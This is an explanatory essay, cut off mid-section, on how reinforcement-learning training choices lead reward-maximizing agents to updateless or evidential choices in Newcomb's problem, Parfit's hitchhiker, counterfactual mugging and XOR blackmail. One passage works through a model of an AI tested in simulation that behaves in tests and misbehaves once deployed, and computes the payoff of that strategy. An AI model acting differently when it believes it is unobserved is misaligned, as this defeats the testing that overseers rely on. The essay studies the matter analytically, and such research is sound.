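# How the training set-up decides whether a reward-maximizing agent chooses updatelessly or evidentially

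## The decision problems, and how a learning agent meets them

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by reward. The agent observes its surroundings, acts, and receives a number that scores the result. Training then adjusts the agent to repeat whatever earned a high score more often. Decision theory, a subject in both philosophy and economics, studies what a rational agent should choose given its beliefs and goals. The two subjects meet when someone or something can predict the agent and responds to the prediction. People seldom face such predictors. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) argues that AI systems may face them often, because others can copy or inspect a system's source code or weights.

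In such settings, two agents that maximize the same reward can still behave differently. When a predictor asks both for money, one may pay and the other refuse. Even if both want and know the same things, their training can produce this difference. It can depend on which earlier choices the training method credits with the reward (makes more or less likely because of it), on whether the agent keeps learning after it makes its observation, and on which version of the agent the predictor reads.

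### Three kinds of choice

An episode is one run of the environment, and the return, R, is the total reward of that episode. A policy, π, is the rule that gives the agent's probability of each action for each observation. Suppose the agent has observed o and is considering an action a. MacDermott and colleagues set the main candidates for what it should maximize side by side. With return in place of their "utility", and E for expected value, they come to this:

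- Causal choice: take the action a with the highest E[R | do(a), o].
- Evidential choice: take the action a with the highest E[R | a, o].
- Updateless choice: find the policy π with the highest E[R | π], then do whatever π prescribes on observing o.

The "do" comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causal models. It means setting the action to a from outside while leaving everything the action does not cause unchanged. The action does not cause a prediction made yesterday, so a causal chooser holds that prediction fixed when it compares actions. An evidential chooser supposes that it has taken a, revises its beliefs about everything connected with a, including the prediction, and compares the results for each action.

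The updateless formula uses a policy where the others use an action, and it does not condition on the observation o. MacDermott and colleagues point out that both changes are necessary, because an agent that selects among policies but still conditions on what it has seen will, in almost any reasonable problem, act as if it were selecting actions. A branch is one of the ways an episode can go, such as heads or tails. Because an updateless agent does not condition on its observation, it can give up reward in the branch it finds itself in. It does so when the ex ante optimal policy, the one with the highest expected return as judged before any observation, requires it.

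In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) defend a close relative of updateless choice. They hold that an agent should choose as though it were fixing the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure runs, including in a predictor's model of the agent. MacDermott and colleagues analyse this as updateless choice plus an unusual, "logical" notion of cause. In a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself, an agent following functional decision theory cooperates, while an updateless agent with the ordinary physical notion of cause defects. The two agents choose alike when a predictor reads the agent's own policy, as in the problems that follow.

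### Four problems

Let p be the agent's probability of some action, q the probability the predictor uses, and J(p,q) the expected return. A predictor with full access to the policy has q = p. Using separate variables lets us ask what happens when one changes and the other is held fixed.

In Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, an agent faces two boxes. One is transparent and holds a small sum. The other is opaque, and a predictor has already put a large sum into it if and only if the predictor expects the agent to leave the small sum behind. The agent may take the opaque box alone (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). Nozick found two seemingly valid ways to reason about it, as *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) recounts, and numbers bring out the conflict. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike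 Environments*, put 5 in the transparent box and 10 in the opaque one. With p as the probability of one-boxing,

J(p,q) = 10q + 5(1 − p).

The agent gets 10 if the predictor has filled the opaque box and 5 more if it takes both boxes. Its expected reward is therefore J = 10q + 5(1 − p), where p is the probability that it one-boxes and q is the probability that the opaque box is full. If q is fixed, J falls by 5 as p goes from 0 to 1, because taking both boxes adds 5 whatever the opaque box contains. If q instead equals p, J is 5 + 5p, which rises from 5 to 10. A causal chooser holds the prediction fixed and two-boxes. An evidential chooser one-boxes because it treats its own one-boxing as a sign that the box is full. An updateless chooser also one-boxes, because it compares whole policies, and one-boxing is worth 10 while two-boxing is worth 5.

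One-boxing can be the better policy even when the predictor is imperfect. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) varied the predictor's accuracy from 0.5 (guessing) to 1, with 1 in the transparent box and 10 in the opaque one. One-boxing was the better policy above an accuracy of 0.55. With 5 in the transparent box, the threshold would be 0.75 by the same calculation. Their agent found the best policy at each accuracy, but they had given it the payoffs and the accuracy in advance, so it planned over policies and had nothing to learn.

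Philosophers have long disputed whether anybody could really face Newcomb's problem. José Luis Bermúdez argues that none of the real-life cases proposed so far qualifies, and has challenged others to describe one in full. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) responds with a detailed account of how a predictor could become accurate enough. There seems to be less reason for doubt when the agent is software. Bell and colleagues note that anyone who knows an AI's source code may be able to predict the distribution from which it draws its actions, even if it acts pseudo-randomly.

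Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, moves the choice to a point after the prediction has taken effect. An agent is dying in the desert. A driver with a keen eye for lies will take the agent to the city only if she expects it to pay her on arrival, and she has no means of enforcing payment. Let rescue be worth 10 and let paying cost 1. With p as the probability of paying once in the city,

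J(p,q) = q(10 − p).

An agent that always pays gets 9, and one that never pays gets 0 because the driver leaves it behind. But the agent chooses in the city, after the rescue, when paying leaves it with 9 instead of 10. Causal and evidential choosers therefore refuse, while an updateless chooser pays. Yudkowsky and Soares show that the hitchhiker problem is equivalent to a Newcomb problem with two transparent boxes, in which the agent sees the large sum before deciding whether to leave the small one. With $1,000 in one box, a possible $1,000,000 in the other, and a predictor that is right 99% of the time, an agent that always takes both boxes averages $11,000. MacDermott and colleagues calculate that an agent committed to leaving the $1,000 whenever the million is there averages $990,010.

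Counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov posed in 2009, is harder to accept, because the agent that pays gets nothing for it. A predictor flips a fair coin. On tails it asks the agent for 1. On heads it gives the agent 10 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. With p as the probability of paying on tails,

J(p,q) = 5q − 0.5p.

A policy of paying is worth 4.5 and a policy of refusing is worth 0. But an agent that hears the request knows that the coin fell tails and that it can't get the 10. Causal and evidential choosers refuse, and an updateless chooser pays. According to GreaterWrong's *Counterfactual Mugging*, which gives the original stakes as $100 and $10,000, people generally agree that an agent should commit to paying before the flip if it can, but disagree about whether an agent that made no commitment should pay. The same page distinguishes this problem from the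 hitchhiker, where the disposition to pay benefits the same agent that later pays. Here the benefit goes to a possible self that saw heads.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes a less contrived but equivalent card game in which nobody asks for money. Alice draws a card, high or low with equal chance, and may show it to Bob, who reasons well about her. Bob then states his probability that the card is high, and Alice loses the square of that number in dollars. If the card is low, she can show it and lose nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob can infer that any hidden card is high, so she loses a full dollar on each high card, or 50 cents on average. If she never shows a card, Bob can do no better than say one half, and she loses 25 cents every time. To keep her high cards secret, Alice has to give up the 25 cents she could save by showing a low one.

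XOR blackmail takes its name from the logician's "exclusive or". The owner of a house hears a rumour of termites, which would cost 1,000,000. Let the chance that the rumour is true be 1%. An honest but greedy predictor finds out whether it is true and sends a letter asking for 1,000 if and only if exactly one of these holds: the house has termites, or the owner will pay on receiving the letter. (Yudkowsky objects to the name on LessWrong's *termite dilemma* page, since this is not what people normally mean by blackmail.)

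Once the letter has come, an owner who pays must have a sound house and loses 1,000, while an owner who refuses must have termites and loses 1,000,000. Paying is therefore much better news, so an evidential chooser pays. But paying has no effect on whether the house has termites, so a causal chooser refuses. An updateless chooser also refuses, because it compares the average losses of the two policies. An owner whose policy is to pay gets the letter in the 99% of cases where the house is sound, at an average cost of 990. If the policy is to refuse, the letter comes only in the 1% of cases where the house has termites, and the owner pays nothing. The average termite loss is 10,000 under either policy, so the expected return is J(1,1) = −10,990 for paying and J(0,0) = −10,000 for refusing.

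| Problem | Causal | Evidential | Updateless | Expected return of each fixed policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque Newcomb | two-box | one-box | one-box | one-box 10, two-box 5 |
| Parfit's hitchhiker | refuse | refuse | pay | pay 9, refuse 0 |
| Counterfactual mugging | refuse | refuse | pay | pay 4.5, refuse 0 |
| XOR blackmail | refuse | pay | refuse | pay −10,990, refuse −10,000 |

Opaque Newcomb is the most famous of the four problems but the least useful for telling updateless from evidential choice. If a trained agent one-boxes, that is evidence only against causal choice. The other three problems do separate updateless from evidential choice, because the agent sees something before it acts: the city, the coin landing tails, or the letter. An agent that pays the driver and ignores the letter is behaving updatelessly, while one that refuses to pay the driver but sends the money the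 letter asks for is behaving evidentially.

### What training does, and what a predictor changes

The choosers described so far knew the payoffs and reasoned from them. A learning agent usually does neither at first. It plays many episodes, and the training method updates its policy based on the returns.

One approach estimates action values. For each observation and action, the agent keeps an estimate of the return that follows, and moves it a little toward each new return. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but occasionally chooses at random to keep gathering data on the other actions. Q-learning is the best-known version.

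Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly, making each sampled action more likely in proportion to the return credited to it. Developers choose which rewards count toward that return. *Reinforced Language Models for Sequential Decision Making* (2025) introduces a policy-gradient method for language-model agents that credits every step with the reward of the entire episode. Other versions count only the reward-to-go, the reward that arrives after the action. Evolution strategies perturb the whole policy, run the altered versions, and keep the changes that raise total return, without assigning credit to single actions.

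Decisions of this sort affect behaviour even when nobody is predicting anything. In *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026), researchers fine-tuned one small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on the same task under different rewards. The model chose much like a planner that works through the remaining steps when it was rewarded for the final outcome, and much like a rule that looks one step ahead when it was rewarded for each step. The difference remained when the researchers reworded the task.

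These training methods were developed on the assumption that the environment responds only to what the agent does. Demski and Garrabrant compare this standard picture to a person playing a video game, who presses buttons and sees images but is not part of the game. A predictor breaks the assumption because the reward for an action then also depends on how likely the agent was to take it.

Bell and colleagues, who call such environments Newcomblike decision processes, illustrate the point with self-driving cars. In their example, a car picks at random each day between careful and aggressive driving, and other drivers don't know which it has picked. Careful days presumably bring enough fewer accidents to justify the slower trips, so the experiment favours careful driving. But once many careful cars are on the road and people learn that they are timid, human drivers start to cut them off, trips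 take longer, and some of the safety benefit disappears. The experiment did not capture this effect because it varied p while holding q fixed, whereas deployment changes both.

Much depends on what the predictor can foresee. A same-sample predictor foresees the action the agent will draw, for instance because it shares the agent's random seed, the number from which a program generates its "random" choices. A fresh-sample predictor knows the policy's probabilities, or draws its own sample from them, but does not know which action the agent will draw.

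Suppose an agent one-boxes half the time in opaque Newcomb. Against a same-sample predictor, one-boxing always returns 10 and two-boxing always returns 5. Against a fresh-sample predictor, the box is full in half of all episodes whichever action the agent draws, so one-boxing averages 5 and two-boxing averages 10. The policy averages 7.5 in both cases, but an agent that compares its actions by their average payoffs would favour one-boxing in the first case and two-boxing in the second. Bell and colleagues observe that an ordinary Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, can represent a predictor that foresees the action itself. They consider a predictor that knows only the action probabilities to be more realistic for AI.

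The distinction also affects the evidential column of the table. If an agent knows its own policy and faces a fresh-sample predictor, its sampled action gives it no further information about the prediction. Conditioning on the action then gives the same answer as holding the prediction fixed, so the agent would two-box and would refuse to pay on receiving the letter. The evidential verdicts therefore assume that the action is informative, either because the predictor is of the same-sample kind or because the agent is unsure of its own policy and learns from its action what sort of agent it is. In XOR blackmail, the sender needs same-sample foresight anyway, because otherwise it could not guarantee that its letter is true when the owner randomizes.

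In the hitchhiker problem, the difficulty is instead that the evidential formula can be undefined. If the driver predicts the agent's draw without error, no agent that will refuse to pay reaches the city, so the formula conditions on an event of probability zero. Demski and Garrabrant describe this divide-by-zero problem for agents that know their own behaviour. A small chance of error, such as the 1% in Yudkowsky and Soares' version, makes the formula defined again and restores the verdict.

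Standard learning agents can do badly when an environment runs a simulation of them. Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021), in *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, built a set of such environments, among them one called Tempting Button. A button appears in a quarter of the turns. Pushing it earns 1, and leaving it alone costs 1. In the remaining turns the agent's action is irrelevant: the environment simulates what the agent would do if there were a button, takes away 1 if the simulated agent pushes, and gives 1 if it does not. With p as the probability of pushing, the expected reward per turn is

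J(p,q) = 0.5 + 0.5p − 1.5q.

Pushing always looks better when q is held fixed, but an agent averages −0.5 if it pushes every button and +0.5 if it never pushes. Over 100,000 steps, the four standard agents that Alexander and colleagues tested averaged between −0.50 and −0.24. Two of them learn action values (Q-learning and its neural-network version, DQN) and two are policy-gradient methods (A2C and PPO), so the name of the method alone does not determine how an agent will behave. The simulated push never entered the real agent's training as an action of its own, which may matter a good deal.

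An agent that never pushed would be acting updatelessly whatever went on inside it, because the term describes behaviour. For example, a program that consists only of a stored probability of paying, with no representation of drivers or predictions, acts updatelessly in the hitchhiker problem if training has raised that probability to 1. A single observed action also doesn't reveal the reasoning behind it. In Yudkowsky and Soares' treatment of XOR blackmail, the causal agent and the functional agent both refuse to pay, but they disagree about what would have happened if they had paid. If the house is infested, the causal agent says that the letter would still have come, the termites would still be there, and it would be $1,000 poorer. The functional agent says that the letter would never have arrived.

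## The view that training on returns selects whole policies

A stored probability of paying reaches 1 only if training pushes it there. On one view, training on expected return does this automatically. It scores a policy by its average return over whole episodes, starting before the coin lands or the letter arrives, so the policy with the best score is the ex ante optimal one. After training, the agent runs the policy without recalculating which action is best once the coin has come up tails, so it pays if the best-scoring policy pays.

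Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, stated the view in a 2015 exchange. *Some work on connecting UDT and Reinforcement Learning* (IAFF-User-111, 2015) had proposed a link between reinforcement learning and updateless decision theory (UDT), the theory that recommends updateless choice. Christiano first answered that the decision theories agree in ordinary reinforcement learning, because the policy there affects the outcome only through the agent's actions. They can differ only if the policy and the outcome are correlated in some other way. Christiano suggested that forgetting could create such a correlation, because an agent that keeps no record of its past can't tell which of several points it has reached and so follows the same rule at all of them. He knew of only one method in use for such problems, direct policy search, which tries out policies and keeps those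 that score well. "If episodes are independent, this is the same as UDT (not CDT)," Christiano wrote, where CDT is causal decision theory.

The claim follows from the formulas, because direct policy search looks for the policy π with the highest E[R | π], the same quantity an updateless chooser maximizes. IAFF-User-111 pointed out that a model which assigns probabilities to whole episodes given the policy can include the further correlation without any forgetting, and Christiano agreed. A predictor that reads the policy, for example, can produce this correlation.

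This view requires episodes to be independent, because otherwise some of a policy's effects show up in the returns of later episodes, perhaps after training has already changed the policy. The average return also has to cover every branch. If developers trained only on episodes where the coin landed tails, paying in counterfactual mugging would have an expected return of −p, and the best policy would be to refuse.

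### The own-action effect and the prediction effect

Let the predictor read the current policy, so that q = p. If training raises p slightly, the expected return changes for two reasons: the agent takes the action more often, and the predictor expects the action more often. By the chain rule, the slope of the expected return is

dJ(p,p)/dp = ∂J/∂p + ∂J/∂q,

where both terms on the right take their values at q = p. The first term is the own-action effect and the second is the prediction effect.

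In counterfactual mugging, J(p,q) = 5q − 0.5p. The own-action effect is −0.5, because the coin falls tails half the time and paying then costs 1. The prediction effect is +5, because the coin falls heads half the time and a predicted payer then gets 10. The total slope is +4.5 at every p, so a learner that follows it ends up always paying, wherever it starts.

| Problem | Own-action effect | Prediction effect | Total slope |
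|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque Newcomb | −5 | +10 | +5 |
| Parfit's hitchhiker | −p | 10 − p | 10 − 2p |
| Counterfactual mugging | −0.5 | +5 | +4.5 |
| Tempting Button | +0.5 | −1.5 | −1 |

In each row the two effects have opposite signs, and the prediction effect is always larger, though in the hitchhiker problem the own-action effect is zero at p = 0 because an agent that never pays never reaches the city. XOR blackmail does not split into these two effects, because the sender foresees the owner's actual draw. Its expected return is −10,000 − 990p, where p is the probability of paying, so a learner that follows the total slope learns to refuse. Following the total slope therefore leads to the updateless choice on all four of the original problems.

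Evolution strategies estimate the total slope directly. For an agent that pays half the time in counterfactual mugging, the method might run one altered version that pays with probability p = 0.6 and another with p = 0.4. If the predictor reads each altered version rather than an earlier one, the first averages a return of 2.7 and the second 1.8. Dividing the difference of 0.9 by the gap of 0.2 gives a slope of 4.5, so the method raises p. It does this without any information that there is a predictor. It needs many episodes, because a single episode returns 10, 0 or −1 and much of that variation comes from the coin.

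Ordinary policy-gradient methods are a problem for the view because they also train on returns but can miss the prediction effect. The reason appears in the derivation in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The probability of an episode is the product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum. When one differentiates this sum with respect to the policy's parameters, the environment's terms drop out because they don't contain those parameters. This lets an agent learn without a model of its surroundings. But if a predictor reads the policy, the environment's terms also depend on the parameters, and the standard formula leaves out their gradient.

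In counterfactual mugging, the formula gives −0.5 and the agent learns to refuse, unless the training algorithm treats the predictor's call to the policy as one of the agent's own actions. Standard agents' poor results in Tempting Button fit this pattern, because an agent that followed the total slope would have stopped pushing the button.

Repeated optimization can miss the prediction effect as well. In *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022) study policies that change the rewards and dynamics of their own environment. They add a regularizing term to the objective and show that, under some assumptions about the dynamics, repeated optimization converges to a "performatively stable" policy, one that is best in the environment it creates. Such a policy need not have the highest J(p,p). In counterfactual mugging, refusing is the best response to any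 fixed q, so without the regularizing term the procedure would stop at a return of 0, even though a return of 4.5 was available. The view therefore seems right about methods that climb J(p,p) itself, but too broad as a claim about all methods that train on returns.

### The predictor's copy as another decision point

Another route to +4.5 starts from causal choice. Jessica Taylor took it in a 2016 post whose title is the result, *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy*. SIA is the self-indication assumption, a rule for assigning probabilities when an agent does not know which of several situations it is in.

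A memoryless Cartesian environment consists of states, actions and observations, an initial state, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action. At each step the agent observes something and acts. It remembers nothing of earlier steps, so its policy depends only on the current observation.

In such an environment, a predictor is a component that runs the agent. In counterfactual mugging, if the coin falls tails, the real agent is asked for money. If it falls heads, the predictor asks a copy of the agent instead and gives the real agent 10 if the copy agrees to pay. The real agent and the copy observe the same thing, so the same number p applies to both. There is no longer a separate q, because the prediction is now the policy's own choice.

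The frequency of a state is the expected number of visits to it in an episode, here 0.5 for the real request and 0.5 for the simulated one. Under the self-indication assumption, the agent's probabilities are proportional to these frequencies, so an agent that hears the request gives probability ½ to being real and ½ to being the copy.

Now suppose the agent chooses causally. If it is real, paying costs it 1. If it is the copy, paying causes the real agent to receive 10. The expected gain from paying is 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × 10 = +4.5, the same as before, so the agent pays, whereas a causal agent certain that it is real would refuse. The calculation assumes that the copy also aims at the return of the whole episode, which seems fair for copies of a trained policy, since they run the same rule.

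Opaque Newcomb works similarly. Every episode includes one visit to the simulated choice and one to the real choice, so each gets probability ½, and the causal gain from one-boxing is 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 5 = 2.5. Multiplying by the two visits gives the total slope of +5. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) proves that, in general, the slope of expected return in the direction of an action equals the expected number of visits to the observation times the action's causal expected return under self-indication probabilities.

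Taylor's theorem can be proved by considering a small change to a policy. Suppose a policy sometimes chooses action b on observation o, and we shift a small probability ε from b to another action a. The chance that this changes the agent's action twice in one episode is of order ε², so for small ε only single changes matter. The expected return then changes by ε times a sum over all states in which the agent observes o. Each state contributes its frequency multiplied by the advantage of a over b in that state. This sum is proportional to the causal gain from a under self-indication probabilities. If it is positive, the shift raises expected return, so the original policy was not ex ante optimal. An ex ante optimal policy therefore never chooses an action that a causal chooser with these probabilities would reject.

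The choice of probabilities matters. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, consider a predictor that tosses a coin. On tails, it simulates the agent and fills the opaque box if the simulation one-boxes. On heads, it fills the box at random, so it is right 75% of the time overall. The agent might be real after heads, real after tails, or simulated. Each situation has frequency ½, so self-indication gives each a probability of ⅓. A rival rule, halving, keeps the probability of heads at ½ and gives the simulation only ¼.

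With $1,000 in the transparent box and a possible $1,000,000 in the other, a causal chooser one-boxes under both rules. If the smaller sum is raised to $400,000, the rules lead to different choices. One-boxing is still the better policy, with an expected value of $750,000 against $650,000 for two-boxing. A causal chooser who assigns probability ⅓ to being in the simulation expects to gain about $67,000 by one-boxing and does so, while one who assigns ¼ expects one-boxing to lose $50,000 and therefore two-boxes.

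### Predictors that run no copy

Taylor's construction needs a predictor that runs the agent. Many predictors would work differently, for example by reading the weights or reasoning by analogy. Cooper and colleagues ask whether a causal chooser can still reach the ex ante optimum by treating the prediction as if it might be a simulation. They describe each predictor by a dependence function F, which maps the agent's probability of an action to the predictor's.

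Sometimes F has exactly the form that a finite number of simulations would produce, so the predictor could be sampling the agent's action several times and responding to the samples. This requires that F can be written as a polynomial with only non-negative coefficients. The earlier argument then carries over, and the ex ante optimal policy is always among those that a causal chooser can accept. Cooper and colleagues extend the result to every differentiable F. They can do so because causal choice depends only on the effect of small changes to the policy, and at any given policy one can choose imagined simulations that reproduce that effect.

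Their example is a prisoner's dilemma between twins. Dorothea cooperates with probability p. Theodora decides twice, forgets the first decision before the second, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. She cooperates each time with probability F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³. Dorothea gets 3 if both cooperate, 2 if both defect, 5 if she alone defects and 0 if she alone cooperates, so her expected return is 2(1 − p) + 3F(p)².

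This F would result if Theodora ran three simulations of Dorothea at each decision, followed the majority with probability 5/6, and otherwise did the opposite. Over two decisions there are six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so Dorothea assigns probability 6/7 to being simulated. A causal chooser with that belief can settle on cooperating with probability 0, about 0.36 or about 0.88. Cooperating with probability 0.88 is the ex ante optimum, worth about 2.19. Never cooperating is worth about 2.08, and cooperating with probability 0.36 is worth about 1.68, the lowest value of any policy.

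The approach fails for some discontinuous predictors F. Cooper and colleagues prove that in these cases, no reasonable assignment of probabilities makes the ex ante optimum acceptable to a causal chooser. By "reasonable" they mean, roughly, that the agent takes seriously the possibility of being any exact copy that exists and ignores situations that cannot arise.

Discontinuity is also a problem for gradient training. Suppose that in opaque Newcomb the predictor fills the box if and only if the agent's probability p of one-boxing is at least 0.9. The best policy one-boxes with probability exactly 0.9 and earns 10.5 on average. But on either side of the threshold, the slope of expected return with respect to p is −5, so a learner that starts at p = 0.5 moves toward two-boxing and ends up earning 5. It would discover the 10 in the filled box only if a perturbation were large enough to cross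 the threshold.

### Policies that no small change improves

The converse of Taylor's theorem fails in the twins case, where a causal chooser with self-indication probabilities can accept policies that are far from optimal. A gradient learner will not normally stay at a minimum like 0.36, because any small change to its policy moves it away, but it can end up on the lower of two peaks.

The absent-minded driver is the standard illustration. A driver passes two exits that look the same and can't remember at the second whether there was a first. In one variant, leaving at the first exit is worth 1, leaving at the second is worth 0, and continuing past both is worth 2. With c as the probability of continuing,

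J(c) = 1 − c + 2c².

The slope is 4c − 1, which is negative below c = 0.25 and positive above it. A learner that starts above 0.25 therefore moves to c = 1 and earns 2, while one that starts below 0.25 moves to c = 0 and earns 1.

Causal reasoning supports the worse policy, which is to always exit. A driver who always exits can be sure of being at the first exit, because such a driver never reaches the second. Continuing just this once would lead to the second exit, where the driver would leave and get 0 instead of 1. One critic of Taylor's result called this reasoning crazy, given that continuing is obviously the right plan. But it accurately describes what happens to a learner that follows the slope. Starting from c = 0, an evolution strategy would find no improvement until it tried a version with c above 0.5.

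An agent stuck at c = 0 is not making the updateless choice, because it has not found the ex ante optimal policy. But it fails for a different reason than the agent that refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging. Its training optimized the policy's returns across all situations, but converged to the wrong local optimum.

Evidential reasoning does better in the driver's case, because a driver who supposes that any change in c applies at both exits compares J(c) for every c and picks 1. Tewolde and colleagues show that every ex ante optimal policy passes this evidential test, and that every policy that passes it also passes the causal one. Neither statement holds in reverse. In one of their games, the agent can face two different observations, and its expected return is 5lrx + r(1 − x), where l and r are the probabilities of two of the three actions at the first observation and x is the probability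 of one of the two actions at the second. The policy with r = 1 and x = 0 earns 1, and no change at a single observation improves it. Setting l = r = ½ and x = 1 earns 1.25, but the agent has to change its behavior at both observations together, and only a comparison of whole policies is sure to find that change.

Such a comparison can take a lot of computation. Tewolde and colleagues prove that finding the ex ante optimum is NP-hard in general, even with a single observation and at most three moves in an episode. Unless P = NP, no training method that runs in polynomial time can always find it.

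In practice, gradient methods often do better than this suggests. In *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran several of them on 61 problems in which the agent forgets. All the gradient methods reached the optimum in the listed instances where an exact solver had established it. On harder instances they sometimes fell short. In one randomly generated problem, plain gradient descent settled at 0.55, although the solver had already found a policy worth 0.69. The researchers also constructed a problem in which every gradient method ends up arbitrarily far below the best policy. All these methods computed exact gradients from a full description of the problem, so the experiments test how well the methods optimize when they have the right gradient. They don't show whether training on sampled episodes would find that gradient.

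Some of the 61 problems model the testing of an AI system in simulation. In the simplest, the agent earns 10 for misbehaving once deployed and 1 for behaving, and gets nothing if it misbehaves in a test. It cannot tell tests from deployment. The tester holds a first test with probability 4/5 and, if the agent passes, a second with probability 4/5. With g as the probability of behaving,

J(g) = (0.2 + 0.16g + 0.64g²)(10 − 9g).

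The first factor is the chance of reaching deployment, and the second is what the agent earns there. The best policy behaves about 55% of the time and earns about 2.43. Always misbehaving is a second, lower peak that earns 2. A gradient learner reaches this lower peak if it starts with g below about 0.02.

Aryal and colleagues avoid lower peaks by checking policies one by one. Their agent keeps a grid of candidate policies, computes the worst expected return that its hypotheses allow for each, and follows the policy whose worst case is highest. The two effects explain why it switched to one-boxing at a predictor accuracy of 0.55. At accuracy α, the predictor expects one-boxing with probability p(2α − 1) + (1 − α), which multiplies the prediction effect by 2α − 1. With their payoffs, the total slope is then 10(2α − 1) − 1, which is zero at α = 0.55 and positive above it. The experiment supports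 the claim that comparing whole policies leads to one-boxing. But the agent did no learning, so the experiment provides little evidence on whether training on returns amounts to such a comparison.

The "infra-Bayesian" theory behind this agent also has a rule for problems in which the agent observes something before it acts. When an observation rules out a branch, an ordinary Bayesian update discards whatever the agent would have earned there, but the infra-Bayesian update keeps that value as a fixed amount, to make later choices consistent with the ranking made before the observation. The Newcomb experiment did not test this rule, because the agent chose before observing anything.

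## The view that learning from past payoffs gives evidential choices

A learner can also evaluate single actions instead of whole policies. For each observation o and action a, it can average the returns of all past episodes in which it observed o and then did a, and choose the action with the highest average for its current observation. As episodes accumulate, each average approaches E[R | a, o], the expected return given the action and the observation. An evidential chooser maximizes this quantity, so the learner ends up choosing evidentially without a theory of evidence or prediction.

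In *Doing what has worked well in the past*, Oesterheld (2018) starts from the point that decision theories are hard to test because nobody can observe what the other action would have earned in the same episode. A learner can still follow the law of effect, which the psychologist Edward Thorndike drew from animal experiments, by doing what has led to high rewards in similar problems. Oesterheld shows that such a learner follows evidential decision theory. Oesterheld admits that the proof is trivial, but people often find this description of the theory surprising.

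Suppose the predictor is right 90% of the time, the transparent box holds $1,000, and the opaque box may hold $1,000,000. One-boxing episodes average $900,000 and two-boxing episodes average $101,000. A causal chooser would say that two-boxing adds $1,000 in every episode, but the learner's past payoffs don't show this because it makes only one choice per episode.

The argument assumes that the learner keeps trying every action after every observation, since an action it never takes has no average payoff. It also assumes that the learner's next action will be related to the prediction in the same way as its past actions were. Even when both assumptions hold, the evidential formula can favour two-boxing, which has the higher average payoff against a fresh-sample predictor. A learner that shifts toward two-boxing is still maximizing E[R | a, o], but the evidential and causal choices are the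 same in this case.

### Selection among types

One-boxing can go with higher payoffs even if the predictor doesn't foresee each draw, as long as agents differ and the predictor can tell them apart. In *An Indirect-Evolution Approach to Newcomb's Problem*, Albert and Heiner (2001) randomly match players from two populations, predictors and predictees. The predictors observe a predictee's type and use it to predict the predictee's choice. Some predictees follow what the paper calls the Backtracking Principle. They take their own predictability into account when they calculate expected utility, and they one-box. The others follow the Disconnection Principle, which ignores predictability, and they two-box.

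When agents' choices are predictable, evolution favours the backtrackers. Albert and Heiner use a causal analysis to prove that this result needs no unusual assumptions about causation. An agent's type can cause both the prediction and the choice, so the choice does not have to affect whether the box was filled earlier.

The result is equally consistent with the evidential view and with the view that training selects whole policies. Evolution here selects among types by their average payoffs, and a type is in effect a policy. In opaque Newcomb, comparing policies and comparing actions both lead to one-boxing, but in XOR blackmail they lead to different choices. Refusing is the better policy there, so selection among types should favour refusers, whereas a learner that averages the payoffs of its own actions learns to pay.

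### The averages in XOR blackmail

The sender of the termite letter is a same-sample predictor, so agents that pay receive the letter only when the house is sound, and agents that refuse receive it only when the house has termites. The table gives the average return in each case, with the share of episodes in brackets.

| What the owner will do | Letter comes | No letter comes | All episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
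| Pay | −1,000 (99%) | −1,000,000 (1%) | −10,990 |
| Refuse | −1,000,000 (1%) | 0 (99%) | −10,000 |

The learner acts only when a letter comes, so it sees only the first column of averages, where paying looks better by 999,000. More experience will not change this, because both averages are correct.

The last column favours refusing because it also reflects how often each outcome occurs. Owners who pay and owners who refuse both lose 1,000,000 whenever there are termites, but those who pay get no letter in those episodes, so the loss never counts against paying. Owners who refuse lose nothing in 99% of episodes, but they get no letter in those episodes either, so they don't count in favour of refusing.

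An action-value learner that starts with both estimates at zero switches to refusing after its first payment, because refusing then looks better. From then on, except when it explores by paying, it gets a letter only when the house has termites. The first of these letters brings a return of −1,000,000, so the learner goes back to paying. A policy-gradient learner also learns to pay if its training algorithm gives no credit to the draws in episodes without a letter.

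Averaging within the observation also leads to refusal in counterfactual mugging, where payers get −1 after tails and refusers get 0. In the hitchhiker problem, the result depends on whether the driver makes mistakes. If she foresees every draw, no refuser reaches the city, so the learner never sees what refusing there would earn. It will keep paying if its initial estimate for refusing was below 9. If the driver is wrong 1% of the time, an exploratory refusal occasionally goes unforeseen and earns 10, so the learner eventually stops paying. It then averages 0.1 per episode, because she nearly always leaves it in the desert, while a policy of paying would have averaged 8.91.

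### When an overseer sets the reward

In these examples the reward is the payoff itself. *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems* (Oesterheld, 2019) considers an agent that instead maximizes a score from an overseer, which might be a person or a program. The overseer scores each action by estimating U, a measure of what the system's designer wants. It can use the ordinary conditional expectation E[U | a, o], where o is now what the overseer observes, or the causal version E[U | do(a), o]. The agent can also pursue the score evidentially or causally, so the system contains two decision theories that may conflict.

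Oesterheld compares two versions of Newcomb's problem. In one, the overseer eventually sees how much money the agent made. In the other, someone secretly invests the money in what the designer wants, and the overseer sees only which boxes the agent took.

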